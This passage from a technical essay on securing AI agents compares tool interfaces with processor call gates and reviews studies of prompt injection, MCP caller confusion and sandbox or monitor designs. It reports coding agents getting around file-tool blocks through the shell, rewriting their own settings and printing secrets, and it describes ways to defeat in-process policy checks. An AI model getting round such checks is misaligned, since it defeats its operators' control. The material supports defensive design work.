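Programmers were still making these errors more than four decades later, in software for enclaves. An enclave is a region of memory that the processor protects from all other software on the machine, including the operating system. People use enclaves to keep secrets, such as encryption keys, on computers they do not fully trust. Outside software can call an enclave only at a predefined entry point. After that, protection depends mostly on a runtime, a software library that checks and prepares the caller's input for the program inside.

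Van Bulck, Oswald and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Two Worlds*, read the code of eight open-source runtimes, including those from Intel, Microsoft and Google. They found 35 flaws, at least one in every runtime. Twenty-five concerned arguments and return values, and the other 10 concerned processor state such as flags and the stack pointer. Five flaws or groups of flaws received entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

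In seven of the eight runtimes, the enclave is part of an ordinary program's address space, and its code can use memory both inside and outside the enclave. A caller can therefore pass a large input as a pointer to ordinary memory. If the caller instead passes a pointer to the enclave's own memory, the enclave's code may reveal or overwrite a secret that the caller could not reach. Van Bulck and colleagues call this a confused deputy problem and found missing pointer checks in five of the eight runtimes.

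Graphene-SGX, which runs unmodified Linux programs in enclaves, did not check the pointers to a program's command-line arguments. Researchers changed one of these pointers to point into the enclave, and a program that prints its arguments then printed the enclave's secrets.

In Microsoft's Open Enclave, automatically generated code correctly rejected a pointer into the enclave but then wrote the resulting error code to that same address. An attacker could exploit this through an older calling routine that the developers had not removed. A second routine in Open Enclave had no such check. The researchers used these flaws to overwrite part of an encryption key in a sample application.

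When a caller passed text to an enclave, Intel's development kit first measured the text's length by scanning for the zero byte that marks the end, and only then checked that the text lay outside the enclave. It therefore rejected bad pointers only after scanning secret memory. An attacker with control of the operating system could interrupt the scan after every instruction and count its steps, which revealed the positions of zero bytes. This attack recovered a complete encryption key after an average of 881 encryptions. Intel changed the kit so that code outside the enclave supplies the length as another untrusted argument, which lets the enclave check the whole range before it reads any of the text.

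Some dangerous inputs were not ordinary arguments. The x86 direction flag determines whether certain instructions move forward or backward through memory. Compiled code assumes that the flag is set to forward, but the runtimes from Intel and Microsoft did not reset it on entry, so a caller could set it to backward and make the enclave corrupt its own memory. The programmers had failed to treat the flag as an input, as had happened with the register in the Multics master-mode flaw.

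Van Bulck and Alder, in *Ramming Enclave Gates*, later reported more than 40 such flaws after over two years of research. These figures do not show how common argument errors are compared with other kinds, because the researchers examined only the boundary between an enclave and its callers. Tools that generate checks do not prevent all of these errors. Intel's kit inserts pointer checks automatically, but a programmer can turn them off for a particular argument. The developers of Google's Asylo, which is built on that kit, had turned them off in 14 places and in several of those had not written a sufficient check of their own.

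Besides a fixed entry point, a gate needs a trustworthy record of who is asking, stored where the caller cannot change it. The code behind the gate must check each argument against that party's privilege level before using it, and must then use the exact value it checked. If an argument has passed through several parties, the immediate caller may be the wrong one to check. In the invoice example, the immediate caller of `pay_invoice` is always the model, but the account number came from a stranger. A provenance label, which records the sources that influenced a piece of data, would preserve that fact.

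## When a tool call works as a gate, tested on deployed agents

An agent's tool list works as a table of gates only if the harness, or the system underneath it, protects the list as firmly as the processor and operating system protect the table on x86.

### Five conditions for a gate

Five conditions for a tool interface follow from the way gates work on x86 and in Multics:

1. The harness fixes the entry points. The model can only name a listed tool, and each name leads to a routine that the harness chose.
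2. No other path leads to the same resource.
3. The model cannot change the list of tools or the permissions that go with it.
4. The privileged side keeps its own working state, such as credentials and records, out of the model's reach.
5. The machine records who is calling, so a caller cannot choose its own identity.

The office assistant that pays invoices could meet the first condition and fail all the others. Its model can start `pay_invoice` only at the beginning. But if the bank password is in a file on the user's computer, the model can use `run_shell` to read it and contact the bank directly. If the harness keeps its settings in an ordinary file, a shell command can raise the payment limit. If `pay_invoice` keeps its list of approved accounts among the user's documents, a shell command can add the stranger's account. If the tool takes the requester's name as an argument, the model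 can fill in any name.

Most of these conditions are versions of requirements that Anderson (1972) set out for the US Air Force in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. The requirements are for a reference monitor, the mechanism that checks each access to a resource. It must run on every access, the programs it governs must be unable to alter it, and it must be small and simple enough for someone to show that it is correct.

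A single path to the resource and a fixed entry point let the monitor run on every access. Keeping the tool list, permissions and working state out of the model's reach prevents tampering. The monitor also needs a reliable record of the caller to apply any rule about who may do what, though this is not one of Anderson's criteria. But a tool can meet all five conditions and still be impossible to verify, because a gate can lead to a routine too large for anyone to check.

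Suppose the developer instead writes in the prompt that the assistant must never pay into a new account. Li and colleagues argue that such a rule meets none of the three criteria. The model might not follow it, so it does not govern every payment. The stranger's email can override it because both reach the model in the same input. And its effect depends on a neural network whose behavior nobody can verify in advance. They rate training methods such as the instruction hierarchy slightly higher because these partly resist bypassing, but still find them open to tampering and impossible to verify.

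Defenses outside the model do better in the same audit. A hook, which can intercept and block a tool call, counts as tamper-proof and impossible to bypass. A sandbox that the operating system imposes on the whole agent meets all three criteria. These ratings describe each kind of mechanism at its best. A check protects only the path it covers, and even there it can fail if an argument changes after it is checked but before it is used. That problem defeated earlier programs that intercepted system calls, and Li and colleagues expect hooks to have it too, although they did not test this.

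### A checklist from operating-system textbooks

Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks, in 19 groups such as files, networking and identity. For each mechanism, they looked for a counterpart in the documentation and source code of five agent systems and in research from 2022 to 2026. Starting from textbooks let them notice protections that agents lack altogether and that a list of known attacks would miss, such as a clock that other software cannot set.

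They found that 11 of the 116 mechanisms carry over to agents essentially intact, and 65 are missing. Another 26 are degraded, meaning the function exists but its protection depends on the model's cooperation or on a check that another path bypasses. The remaining 14 exist in a changed form. For example, resuming a session restores its text but not its running state. Nine of the 116 are also labeled "novel" because they involve a problem that operating systems do not have, such as a resource that is also money.

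Most of the missing mechanisms are protections. Only four of the 11 mechanisms that carry over are protections, and all four operate at the boundary between the agent and its host computer. They can limit the damage an agent does to the rest of the computer, but they do not separate a stranger's email from the payment tool inside the agent.

Li and colleagues reached 84 of the 116 verdicts behind these counts by analyzing documentation and design themselves. A verdict of "missing" means that they found no counterpart, though one may exist. They tested only 25 mechanisms, in 13 experiments. The results matched the analysis for 16 mechanisms, refined it for seven, and changed the verdict from "missing" to "degraded" for two. They chose mechanisms they could test safely and gave priority to those the documentation left unclear, so the untested verdicts may be more or less reliable than the tested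 ones.

The experiments used three command-line coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Each run took place in a fresh container (an isolated environment with its own files) with no route to the internet. In scripted runs, a script replaced the model and issued the agent's own tool calls, to show whether the harness blocks an action regardless of what a model would decide. In other runs, a real model, gpt-6.1-sol, chose the actions, and the researchers repeated each of these tests five times.

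They judged the outcome by the files and processes in the container because tool output could mislead. One tool printed "deleted" for a command that the agent's software had refused. They also tested three permission modes: the default, an "edits" mode that accepts file changes without asking, and a "bypass" mode that turns off the usual approvals and restrictions.

### Checks that belong to a single tool

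In one experiment, the agent had to write a file outside its workspace, the folder assigned to it. To guard this boundary, Gemini CLI's file tool checks the path in its own code. In the default and edits modes, Codex CLI relies on a sandbox in the operating system's kernel, and Claude Code asks the user for approval.

Gemini CLI's file tool blocked the write even in bypass mode, including when the path went through a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. But a shell command could reach the same location. With the real model in control, Gemini CLI's agent wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked it. The task itself asked for the file, so no attacker had to prompt the model to get around the block.

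An x86 processor checks every transfer of control, whichever instruction a program uses. Gemini CLI's path check belongs to one tool, and in bypass mode the shell has no similar check. The bypass-mode results for Claude Code and Codex CLI are less informative, since a user who selects that mode has asked for fewer checks. Li and colleagues write that the shell gets around the protections of all three products, but their detailed results support this only for bypass mode. Outside that mode, Codex CLI's sandbox and Claude Code's approval prompt still worked. Codex CLI's sandbox comes closest to a gate because it restricts the whole process and therefore every tool the process runs.

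Network access followed a similar pattern. The agent had to fetch a page from a host on the private network. The built-in fetch tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI block private addresses, and Codex CLI has none. In scripted runs, a shell command reached the host under all three products. With the real model, Codex CLI's agent reached it in all five runs and Gemini CLI's agent in one. Claude Code's agent never tried.

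All three products ran the same model, so the difference probably comes from their system prompts, tools and tool descriptions, whose effects the researchers did not separate. Claude Code's harness would have let the request through, so its result reflects how the model behaved under one set of instructions.

The agents could also change their own settings. All three wrote to their settings files in bypass mode, and Gemini CLI also did so in edits mode, in all five runs of each combination. The Gurong.A worm similarly installed its own call gate. The researchers did not check whether the products adopted the altered settings, but agents load their configuration files at the start of every session, so a change could take effect later.

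| Action | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write outside the workspace with the file tool, bypass mode | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Same write through the shell, bypass mode | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Reach an internal host with the built-in fetch tool | Refused | No such tool | Refused |
| Reach the same host through the shell | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
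| Write to the agent's own settings file | In bypass mode | In bypass mode | In bypass and edits modes |

### Secrets, sub-agents and sender labels

x86 protects a privileged routine with a separate stack, but the three coding agents had no similar protection for secrets. Under each of them, a process could read the environment variables of another process run by the same user. Programs often keep API keys (passwords for online services) in these variables. When Li and colleagues asked the real model to read such a secret, Codex CLI's agent printed it in all five runs and Claude Code's in four. Gemini CLI's agent masked it each time, but the masking came from the model, and the harness had not prevented the read. In bypass mode, Claude Code and Codex CLI also let an agent rewrite its own session record.

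A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to handle part of a task. Li and colleagues tested three products in three modes, five times each, and in all 45 runs a sub-agent could write outside the workspace exactly when its parent could. Starting a sub-agent would be a natural point to reduce authority, as a Multics procedure could by moving to a higher-numbered ring. If the office assistant worked like these products, a sub-agent that only had to summarize strangers' emails would start with all its parent's file access.

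The products differed in how reliably they recorded who had written a message. When a sub-agent finishes, the harness gives its report to the parent model with a label naming the sender. In one test, the report contained a forged label. Claude Code rewrote the forgery, and Gemini CLI enclosed the report in a data format that kept the forgery separate from the real label. Codex CLI inserted the report unchanged under a plain-text label, so the forged line looked like a real one. The test did not measure whether the forgery changed what the parent model did.

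All of these results come from one model and from fixed versions of the products: Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0. An update could change any of the results. The researchers also ran the products without their interactive interfaces, where a person might have noticed and stopped some of the actions. With only five repetitions, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends down to 57% even if all five runs agree. The scripted results are firmer because they do not depend on a model's output. None of the experiments measured how often a real attack would succeed.

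### Assistants that serve several people

A coding agent usually works for one developer. Pirch and colleagues studied assistants that can take messages from several people, so the caller's identity matters more. The best known, OpenClaw, is open source, runs on the user's own computer, and connects to files, messages and online accounts. It can also install skills, which are packages of instructions that sometimes include programs.

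The researchers compared OpenClaw with three related agents. IronClaw is a rewrite of OpenClaw with security as its main goal. Nanobot is designed to be simple, with a core loop of fewer than 6,000 lines of code. NemoClaw, from Nvidia, runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container.

Pirch and colleagues designed 16 attacks and restored each agent's virtual machine to a clean state before every test. The attacker either sent the agent messages or supplied a malicious skill. A monitor in the operating system's kernel watched for the forbidden event, such as a write to a protected file, so the result did not depend on what the agent reported. An attack counted as successful if it worked in any of up to three attempts. The main tests used the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B and mostly kept the agents' default settings.

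| Agent | Main aim | Attacks that applied | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Broad functionality | 16 | 16 |
| IronClaw | Security | 12 | 7 |
| Nanobot | Small code base | 15 | 7 |
| NemoClaw | Restricting OpenClaw from outside | 16 | 11 |

Pirch and colleagues attribute IronClaw's result to its focus on security and its smaller set of features. But the same number of attacks succeeded against Nanobot, even though more applied to it. The researchers had turned on Nanobot's sandbox, which the project recommends but leaves off by default. With it, Nanobot blocked all five attacks on the agent's code, system prompt, environment variables, stored credentials and configuration. IronClaw and NemoClaw each blocked four. IronClaw let an attacker change its configuration, and NemoClaw revealed its system prompt.

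Two attacks worked on all four agents. In one, the attacker made the agent send an unsolicited message to someone else. In the other, a user told the agent a secret and a second user got it by asking the agent. The agent could read both users' sessions, and nothing limited it to the data of the person it was answering. Tymshare's compiler had the same problem when it overwrote the billing file.

The agents also lacked fixed entry points. A skill can change where the system looks for programs, or replace a script that a trusted tool depends on. The tool keeps its name, but calling it then runs the attacker's code. Pirch and colleagues compare this to tampering with the system-call table and recommend that agents make their registered tools impossible to replace. NemoClaw restricts file access and keeps credentials away from the agent, but still lets a skill redirect a trusted tool.

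The researchers repeated the attacks on OpenClaw and IronClaw with three other models. They concluded that the choice of model makes little difference to a substantial part of the attacks. This is truer of IronClaw than of OpenClaw. With GPT-5.5, successful attacks on OpenClaw fell from 16 to five, while those on IronClaw fell from seven to six. OpenClaw's improvement came from the model's refusals, which the researchers did not try to overcome by rewording their requests. The five attacks that IronClaw blocked in the main test failed with all four models, as expected if its code was stopping them.

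### Tool servers that do not know their caller

Many agents use their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The tools run in a separate program, an MCP server, which holds the credentials for a service and carries out the calls it receives. This separation gives the privileged side its own working state, but the server must also identify the caller.

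Suppose a server signs in to Slack once and keeps the login for later calls. If the server accepts requests from any program that can reach it, another program can read and post messages under the same account without having the password. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, call this caller identity confusion.

They built a tool to look for it in the source code of 6,137 MCP servers. The tool finds the point where a request starts a routine and follows the paths from there to sensitive operations, such as writing a file or running a command. On each path it looks for a check that applies to that particular call. If the code contains a check but its effect is unclear, the tool runs the server and tests whether the operation succeeds.

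It classified 2,846 servers (46.4%) as insecure. Some made no check, some checked once and reused the result for every later caller, and others checked only partially or inconsistently. Popular projects had these problems too. In an evaluation on 100 servers, the authorization analysis caught 92.3% of the relevant cases in Python and 90.1% in JavaScript and TypeScript, with false-positive rates below 5%.

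Outsiders can't always exploit an insecure server. The study assumes an attacker can already send requests to the server, but an outsider may be unable to reach one that runs on one person's computer and accepts calls only from that person's agent. A smaller survey gives a better idea of the practical risk. Among 87 widely used open-source MCP projects, Huang and colleagues found eight with authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely.

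An x86 call gate records its caller's privilege level automatically, whereas MCP leaves the equivalent step to each server's developer. Huang and colleagues blame the servers rather than the protocol, which does not prevent developers from checking each caller. But so many separate teams left out the check that the interface deserves part of the blame, as it did with SYSRET.

### Moving the check out of the agent's process

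A developer could add the missing checks by placing a policy layer between the model and its tools. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) presents an open-source toolkit of this kind as a way to bring operating-system-level security to agents. The toolkit includes a policy engine that, according to Cloud Wars, can deny an action before the agent takes it. Claw Times describes another component with rings modeled on a processor's. A new agent starts in ring 3, where it can only read, and can rise as far as ring 0 as its trust score improves.

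Software enforces these rings. According to *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a third-party summary, the checks run in middleware, a layer that intercepts the agent's calls. PolicyLayer, an agent security vendor, reports that this layer attaches to the frameworks developers use to write agents, so it runs inside the agent's own runtime. *Governed MCP* also groups the toolkit with libraries that share the agent's process and privileges.

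Code inside the agent's process could, in principle, rewrite the toolkit's record of the agent's ring unless something else prevents it, unlike a program in the processor's ring 3, which cannot change its own ring. Siddique (2026), a member of the toolkit's team, lists sandboxed execution among the toolkit's features, so the strength of the rings depends on whether the record is outside the sandbox. Another weakness is that the trust score reflects past behavior, so it can still be high when an email with injected instructions changes what the agent does next.

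*Governed MCP* describes three ways to defeat a check that runs in the agent's process. The agent's code can leave out the library that makes the check, replace the library's function with one that approves everything, or change a verdict from "denied" to "allowed" before the harness reads it. All three work even if the library has no flaws, but they require the ability to alter or run code in the process. A model that can only emit calls to a few narrow tools lacks that ability. A malicious plug-in may have it, and a model with a shell may be able to edit the library's files.

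The paper's solution is to put the check in the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental operating system. The agent runs in a sandbox as WebAssembly, a portable code format. It cannot address the kernel's memory, and it can reach the rest of the system only through 18 functions that the kernel provides. Each tool call then passes through six layers:

1. The kernel checks that the request has the right form.
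2. It checks that the agent's trust level permits the tool.
3. It limits how often the agent may call the tool.
4. It searches the arguments for known attack patterns.
5. A language model judges whether the call is dangerous.
6. The kernel applies a set of 12 policy rules.

If the language model is unavailable, the kernel denies every call. The default model takes about 0.36 seconds to evaluate a call, while the other layers and the audit record together take about 11 microseconds.

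The first version of the paper claimed that the system's single gateway covered all 123 paths from agents to the system. A revision in July 2026 withdrew that claim after a deliberate search found 59 paths in total. The gateway covers 43 of them, and another 10 only read metadata or reach nothing that needs protection. The remaining six are system calls that store data, fetch it, or send and receive messages, and they have no check yet. Sandboxed agents cannot make these calls directly, but programs in the processor's ring 3 can.

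The design also falls short of Anderson's requirement that the monitor be verifiable. The kernel has about 194,000 lines of code, and the layer that catches most of the dangerous calls is a language model. The author tested the gateway on 101 tool calls he had labeled himself. It stopped 30 of the 37 dangerous calls and also blocked nine of the 64 harmless ones. Without the language model, it stopped only 10 of the dangerous calls. The kernel can ensure that a call goes through the model, but the model can still misclassify it. In one example, the gateway allowed a shell command that renamed every file in a web server's main folder, hiding the whole site.

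## Choosing the entry points: narrow tools, shells and generated code

The gateway in Anima OS missed a destructive command partly because a shell accepts almost any request, so the gateway had to separate the safe requests from the harmful ones. A gate protects a resource only to the extent that the routine behind it is limited in what it can do. A designer can avoid much of the filtering by giving the agent tools that accept a narrower range of requests.

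### Three ways to pay an invoice

The office assistant's `pay_invoice` tool takes a supplier, an amount and an account number. A narrower version, `pay_invoice(invoice_id)`, would take only an invoice number and look up the supplier, amount and account in the company's records. A wider tool, `pay(account, amount)`, would send any sum to any account. An even wider one, `run_shell(command)`, would run whatever the model writes, including a program that logs in to the bank.

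| Tool | What the model supplies | What a misled model could cause |
|---|---|---|
| `pay_invoice(invoice_id)` | The number of a recorded invoice | Payment of a recorded invoice too early, or twice if the routine does not check |
| `pay(account, amount)` | An account and a sum | A transfer to the stranger of any sum the bank allows |
| `run_shell(command)` | A program | Anything the user's account can do, such as copying the bank password, forwarding the inbox or deleting files |

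The narrowest tool prevents the stranger's email from redirecting a payment because the payment routine never receives the account number in the email. This works only if the model cannot change the supplier records. If the assistant also has a tool for updating suppliers' details, it can put the stranger's account number in the records, and `pay_invoice` will then pay that account. Access to a shell would also remove the protection, just as Gemini CLI's agent used the shell to write a file that its file tool had refused to write. The narrow tool is also less useful, since it cannot pay a new supplier until a person has added that supplier to the records.

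The number of tools in an interface is a poor measure of how much the interface allows. Carey's article *Code Mode* describes a server from the internet company Cloudflare that offers agents two tools, `search()` and `execute()`. Both take a JavaScript program as their argument, and through them an agent can reach more than 2,500 endpoints, the addresses at which Cloudflare's service accepts requests.

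A fixed entry point does little to restrict the caller when the argument is a program. `run_shell` always starts at its first line, as `pay_invoice` does, but it then runs the caller's commands, so the caller chooses nearly everything that happens next.

### A login server with a small monitor

OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, is an example of a narrow interface designed for a caller that an attacker may control. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) describe in *Preventing Privilege Escalation* how they split its server in two. Before the split, the process that handled a connection kept superuser rights, which allow almost anything on the machine, until the connection ended. A bug in the code that read network packets could give those rights to someone who had not logged in.

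After the split, an unprivileged process handles all the network traffic. Until the user logs in, it runs under an identity that nothing else uses, with an empty directory in place of the file system. A second process, the monitor, keeps the superuser rights. When the unprivileged process needs a privileged operation, it sends the monitor a message containing a request number. The monitor looks the number up in a table, checks that the request is valid at that moment and returns the result.

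The valid requests depend on the stage of the login:

1. At the start, the unprivileged process may ask only for certain numbers used to set up encryption and for a signature that proves the server's identity. It may ask for each once.
2. When encryption is working, it may ask only whether a user name is valid.
3. It may then ask the monitor to check a password or another proof of identity.
4. After a successful login, the monitor switches to another table, which covers renewing the encryption keys and opening a terminal.

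The monitor itself checks whether the login succeeded, then starts a new process with the user's rights to replace the unprivileged one. If a request arrives at the wrong stage, the monitor shuts down.

Provos and colleagues also limited what the other process gets from each request. The monitor signs data without releasing the private key, so an attacker who takes over the other process might get a signature but could not get the key. To provide a terminal, the monitor opens it and passes the open file to the other process. That file is a capability of the kind Hardy recommended, because holding it gives permission to use it.

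About two-thirds of the server's code, including its libraries, now ran without special privilege, and the monitor took 900 lines. Provos and colleagues estimated that two-thirds of future bugs would give an attacker no extra rights, assuming bugs are spread evenly through the code. Their review of past flaws is better evidence. They examined five that could give an attacker superuser rights, including one in an outside compression library, and the split contained all five. Logging in took almost exactly as long as before.

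A harness could borrow much of this. It could accept `pay_invoice` only after the user has asked for payments, and accept each invoice number only once. But the SSH protocol fixes the order of its steps in advance, and few agent tasks have a fixed order. Shutting down at the first invalid request is also harder to copy, because a language model will sometimes call the wrong tool even when nobody has attacked it, whereas a correct SSH process never sends an invalid request.

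### Picking from a list or committing to a plan

Some agent tasks are predictable enough for a fixed table. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs, all meant to stop untrusted text from triggering any consequential action after a model has read it.

In the action-selector design, the model turns a request into one or more actions from a predefined list and never sees what they return. A shop's chatbot, for example, might fetch a link to the customer's last order, or point the customer to the password settings or the payment settings. This is the agent design closest to a call gate, because the model selects an entry from a table, perhaps supplying an argument or two, and ordinary code carries out the action. It is even stricter than a call gate, because a routine behind a call gate can return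 data to its caller.

An instruction hidden in a file or email cannot mislead a model that never reads it. The user's own request may still contain an injection, perhaps in text copied from a malicious website. That injection can make the model choose the wrong action, but only from the list.

Plan-then-execute is more permissive. The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted, as Dongol's agents do, and the harness refuses any other call. If the user asks the model to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans one call to read the calendar and another to email the boss's address. An injection in a calendar entry cannot add a call or change the recipient, but it can change the body of the email.

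Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare these designs for an assistant that finds and organizes files. A typical request is to find all tax-related PDFs and move them into a folder called Taxes. The attacker controls the names or contents of some files.

| Design | Usefulness | What a malicious file could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a shell | Can attempt every task, but may also delete files by accident | Any command |
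| Shell, with the user confirming each command | The same tasks, with many prompts that most users can't interpret | Harmful commands that look innocent |
| Action-selector | Only operations written in advance, with little ability to judge what a file is about | No injection, since the model reads no files |
| Plan-then-execute | Tasks whose commands the model can list beforehand | Misuse of the planned commands |

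A plan limits which tools the model uses, so its protection depends on how narrow those tools are. Even if a plan contains only `find` and `mv`, the commands for locating and moving files, an injection can still get the model to search for sensitive documents and move them to a public network drive. For the invoices, a plan to read the email and then make payments would prevent the assistant from forwarding the inbox, but if the payment tool is `pay(account, amount)`, the plan still allows a transfer to the stranger.

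How much usefulness an agent loses by following a fixed plan depends on its job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little, because a message's contents should rarely determine which actions it takes, though its plans would still have to allow for an unknown number of recipients. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because it can no longer check whether a query's results are sufficient. These assessments are based on the designs rather than on measurements.

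### Rules for a single task

A developer who cannot list every useful action in advance can give the agent general tools and narrow them for each task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) does this by putting a check between the agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it under stated conditions on its arguments, and specifies what happens after a refusal. A rule for the office assistant might allow `pay` when `account` is on a list of known suppliers and `amount` is at most 2,000. Rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it, and the check blocks any call that matches no rule. By default, the model receives an error message when a call is blocked and can try something else.

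Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so a language model writes them from the user's task before the agent reads anything untrusted. But for some tasks, the agent can find out what is required only along the way. Suppose the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first rules allow only a search for that email. The list includes a summary of recent messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent needs more tools. One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider, which would also require another tool. Both the legitimate request and the malicious one arrive as text in an email.

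Progent lets the model propose new rules but requires approval for any that would allow additional tool calls. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the rules P allow, new rules P′ take effect automatically only if A(P′) ⊆ A(P). An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can hold together, makes this comparison. A misled model therefore cannot add a permission without approval. Multics applied the same principle to moves between rings.

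Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks with injected instructions, using gpt-4o both to run the agent and to write the rules. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, Slack and office work, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as they did without Progent.

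In these tests Progent automatically approved every loosening of the rules, to imitate a careless user. The results therefore show that the model writes good rules, but they barely test the solver's guarantee. The initial rules without updates cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every loosening, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so the burden on the reviewer was light.

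*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that malicious tool results could lead to an update that relaxes them. The solver addresses the risk of relaxed rules if a careful person handles the approvals. Ensuring that the rules are correct is harder, because a tightening can also be wrong. Suppose the initial rules allow `pay` with any account, since the user's request named none. After reading the invoices, the model proposes to restrict payments to the accounts they mention, including the stranger's. Progent would apply this change without asking anyone, because it is a tightening. If the initial rules had allowed no payments, each account would have required approval, and a person could have checked the number before any money moved.

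### Programs that can reach only supplied functions

In late 2025 Cloudflare and Anthropic each described agents that write a program instead of making tool calls one by one. Both companies mainly wanted to make agents more efficient. In an earlier Cloudflare article, also titled *Code Mode*, Varda and Pai reason that models handle code better than tool calls because their training included a lot of real code and few real tool calls.

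In Varda and Pai's design, the model has a single tool, which runs a TypeScript program. The tool is narrower than `run_shell` because the program runs in a sandbox with no internet connection and can affect the outside world only by calling functions that the harness supplies. These functions correspond to the agent's original tools. Each call goes to a supervisor outside the sandbox, which holds the access keys and adds them to the request. The sandbox starts in milliseconds, so the harness can create a new one for each program and then discard it.

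With generated code, the gates are the functions the code can call, and the tool that runs the code does not by itself give access to anything valuable. If the only payment function is `pay_invoice(invoice_id)`, a misled model can pay only recorded invoices, whatever program it writes. If the function is `pay(account, amount)`, a short loop could empty the account before any result reaches the model or the user.

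The design also keeps secrets away from the model's code. A program cannot leak a bank password that the sandbox does not contain, though it can still misuse the access the password provides. A program with functions for reading and sending email could forward the whole inbox without holding a key.

Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes a similar arrangement in which the agent looks up tool definitions as it needs them. In its example, this reduces the text the model processes from 150,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to 2,000. A program can also copy a meeting transcript from one service to another without passing it through the model. Anthropic presents this as a gain in efficiency and privacy, but it also improves security because an instruction in the transcript cannot affect a model that never receives it.

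In Anthropic's version, agents can save functions they write and reuse them in later tasks. A model misled by injected text might save a harmful function that runs long after that text is gone. Anthropic warns that generated code needs sandboxing, resource limits and monitoring, requirements that direct tool calls avoid.

A single function supplied to sandboxed code can still give that code broad access. The sandbox behind Cloudflare's `execute()` tool has no file system and by default no general internet access, but its one supplied function can send a request to any of the 2,500 endpoints. The user limits this access by choosing permissions when connecting the agent, and according to Carey, the agent receives only the permissions that the user explicitly grants.

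### A gate beneath the shell

Coding agents need to run tests, installers and other people's programs, which do too many different things for a designer to supply a function for each. Rules about the text of a command help only a little, because `python check.py` looks the same whatever the script contains. *AgentKernel* points out that a check on a tool's parameters cannot control what a process started by the tool does afterwards. But every program has to make a system call to open a file or use the network, so a second gate below the shell can check those calls.

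Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, built such a gate for Linux. When a tool tries to use a file, a process or the network, the kernel pauses the system call and asks AgentBouncer for a decision. AgentBouncer describes each request by its operation, its target and, for files, whether it reads or writes. It then works through up to four steps:

1. It reuses any decision it has already made on the same request during the task.
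2. It consults a fixed list of 60 permissions for common operations, such as running the system's own programs.
3. It looks for an earlier permission that covers the whole folder or website.
4. It asks a language model whether the request is necessary for the task and safe.

The model refuses anything unsafe, and it requires more certainty that a request is safe when the request seems less necessary. It might let an agent change the user's shell startup file if the task is to adjust the shell's settings, but not if the task is to edit a README. Because most network traffic is encrypted, a separate proxy decrypts web requests so the model can judge their addresses and contents.

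A refused system call fails with a permission error, and the program can continue. In one test, a malicious tool called `validate_patch` checked a code change as advertised but also tried to delete a system file containing group passwords. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion, and the agent still finished its task.

Joos and Pradel combined 85 harmful goals with four ways of delivering them: injected text, a malicious tool, a planted script and a poisoned code repository. During the 340 resulting attacks, the agent was trying to fix real software bugs reported on GitHub. The agent and AgentBouncer both used the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

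| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Bugs fixed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| AgentSpec (fixed rules about commands) | 28.8% | 63.5% |
| Llama Guard (a model that judges each tool call) | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| AgentSentinel (kills a process after a harmful event) | 33.8% | 76.5% |
| AgentBouncer with only its fixed list | 0% | 8.2% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% |

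AgentSpec's rules refused every command that started Python, which hampered ordinary work, yet 89% of the attacks through malicious tools still succeeded. AgentSentinel monitored what programs did but reacted only afterwards, so 24 attacks had their full effect even though it killed the process. Only the fixed list stopped every attack, but it did so by refusing everything not on it, including the agent's attempts to save its changes to the code.

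The full system added an average of 47 seconds and $0.0036 to a task that otherwise took about a minute. The overhead was this low because the language model made fewer than eight of the roughly 28,000 decisions in each task.

Most of the 36 successful attacks consisted of a step that is not clearly harmful on its own, such as reading a sensitive file. Attacks that wrote malicious code to the shell's startup file succeeded in five of 20 cases, because the model's input included the file's name but not the text being written to it. Two attacks succeeded because AgentBouncer reused earlier decisions. The model's input also includes the user's task and the agent's explanation of its tool call, and an injection can influence both. Attacks that added text to the task succeeded 14.1% of the time, twice the rate of the others.

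Mediating system calls would not replace a narrow payment tool. If the office assistant paid the stranger through a shell, AgentBouncer could pass the request to the bank, including the account number, to its model for review. But the task requires requests to the bank, and nothing at the system-call level records which account belongs to the supplier.

### Callers that can find software flaws

The security of a narrow interface also depends on the code behind it. A misled model might pass a bad argument, but it might also look for a bug in the payment routine, the sandbox or the monitor. Provos and colleagues assumed that the operating system's interface was secure, and Joos and Pradel also trust the kernel.

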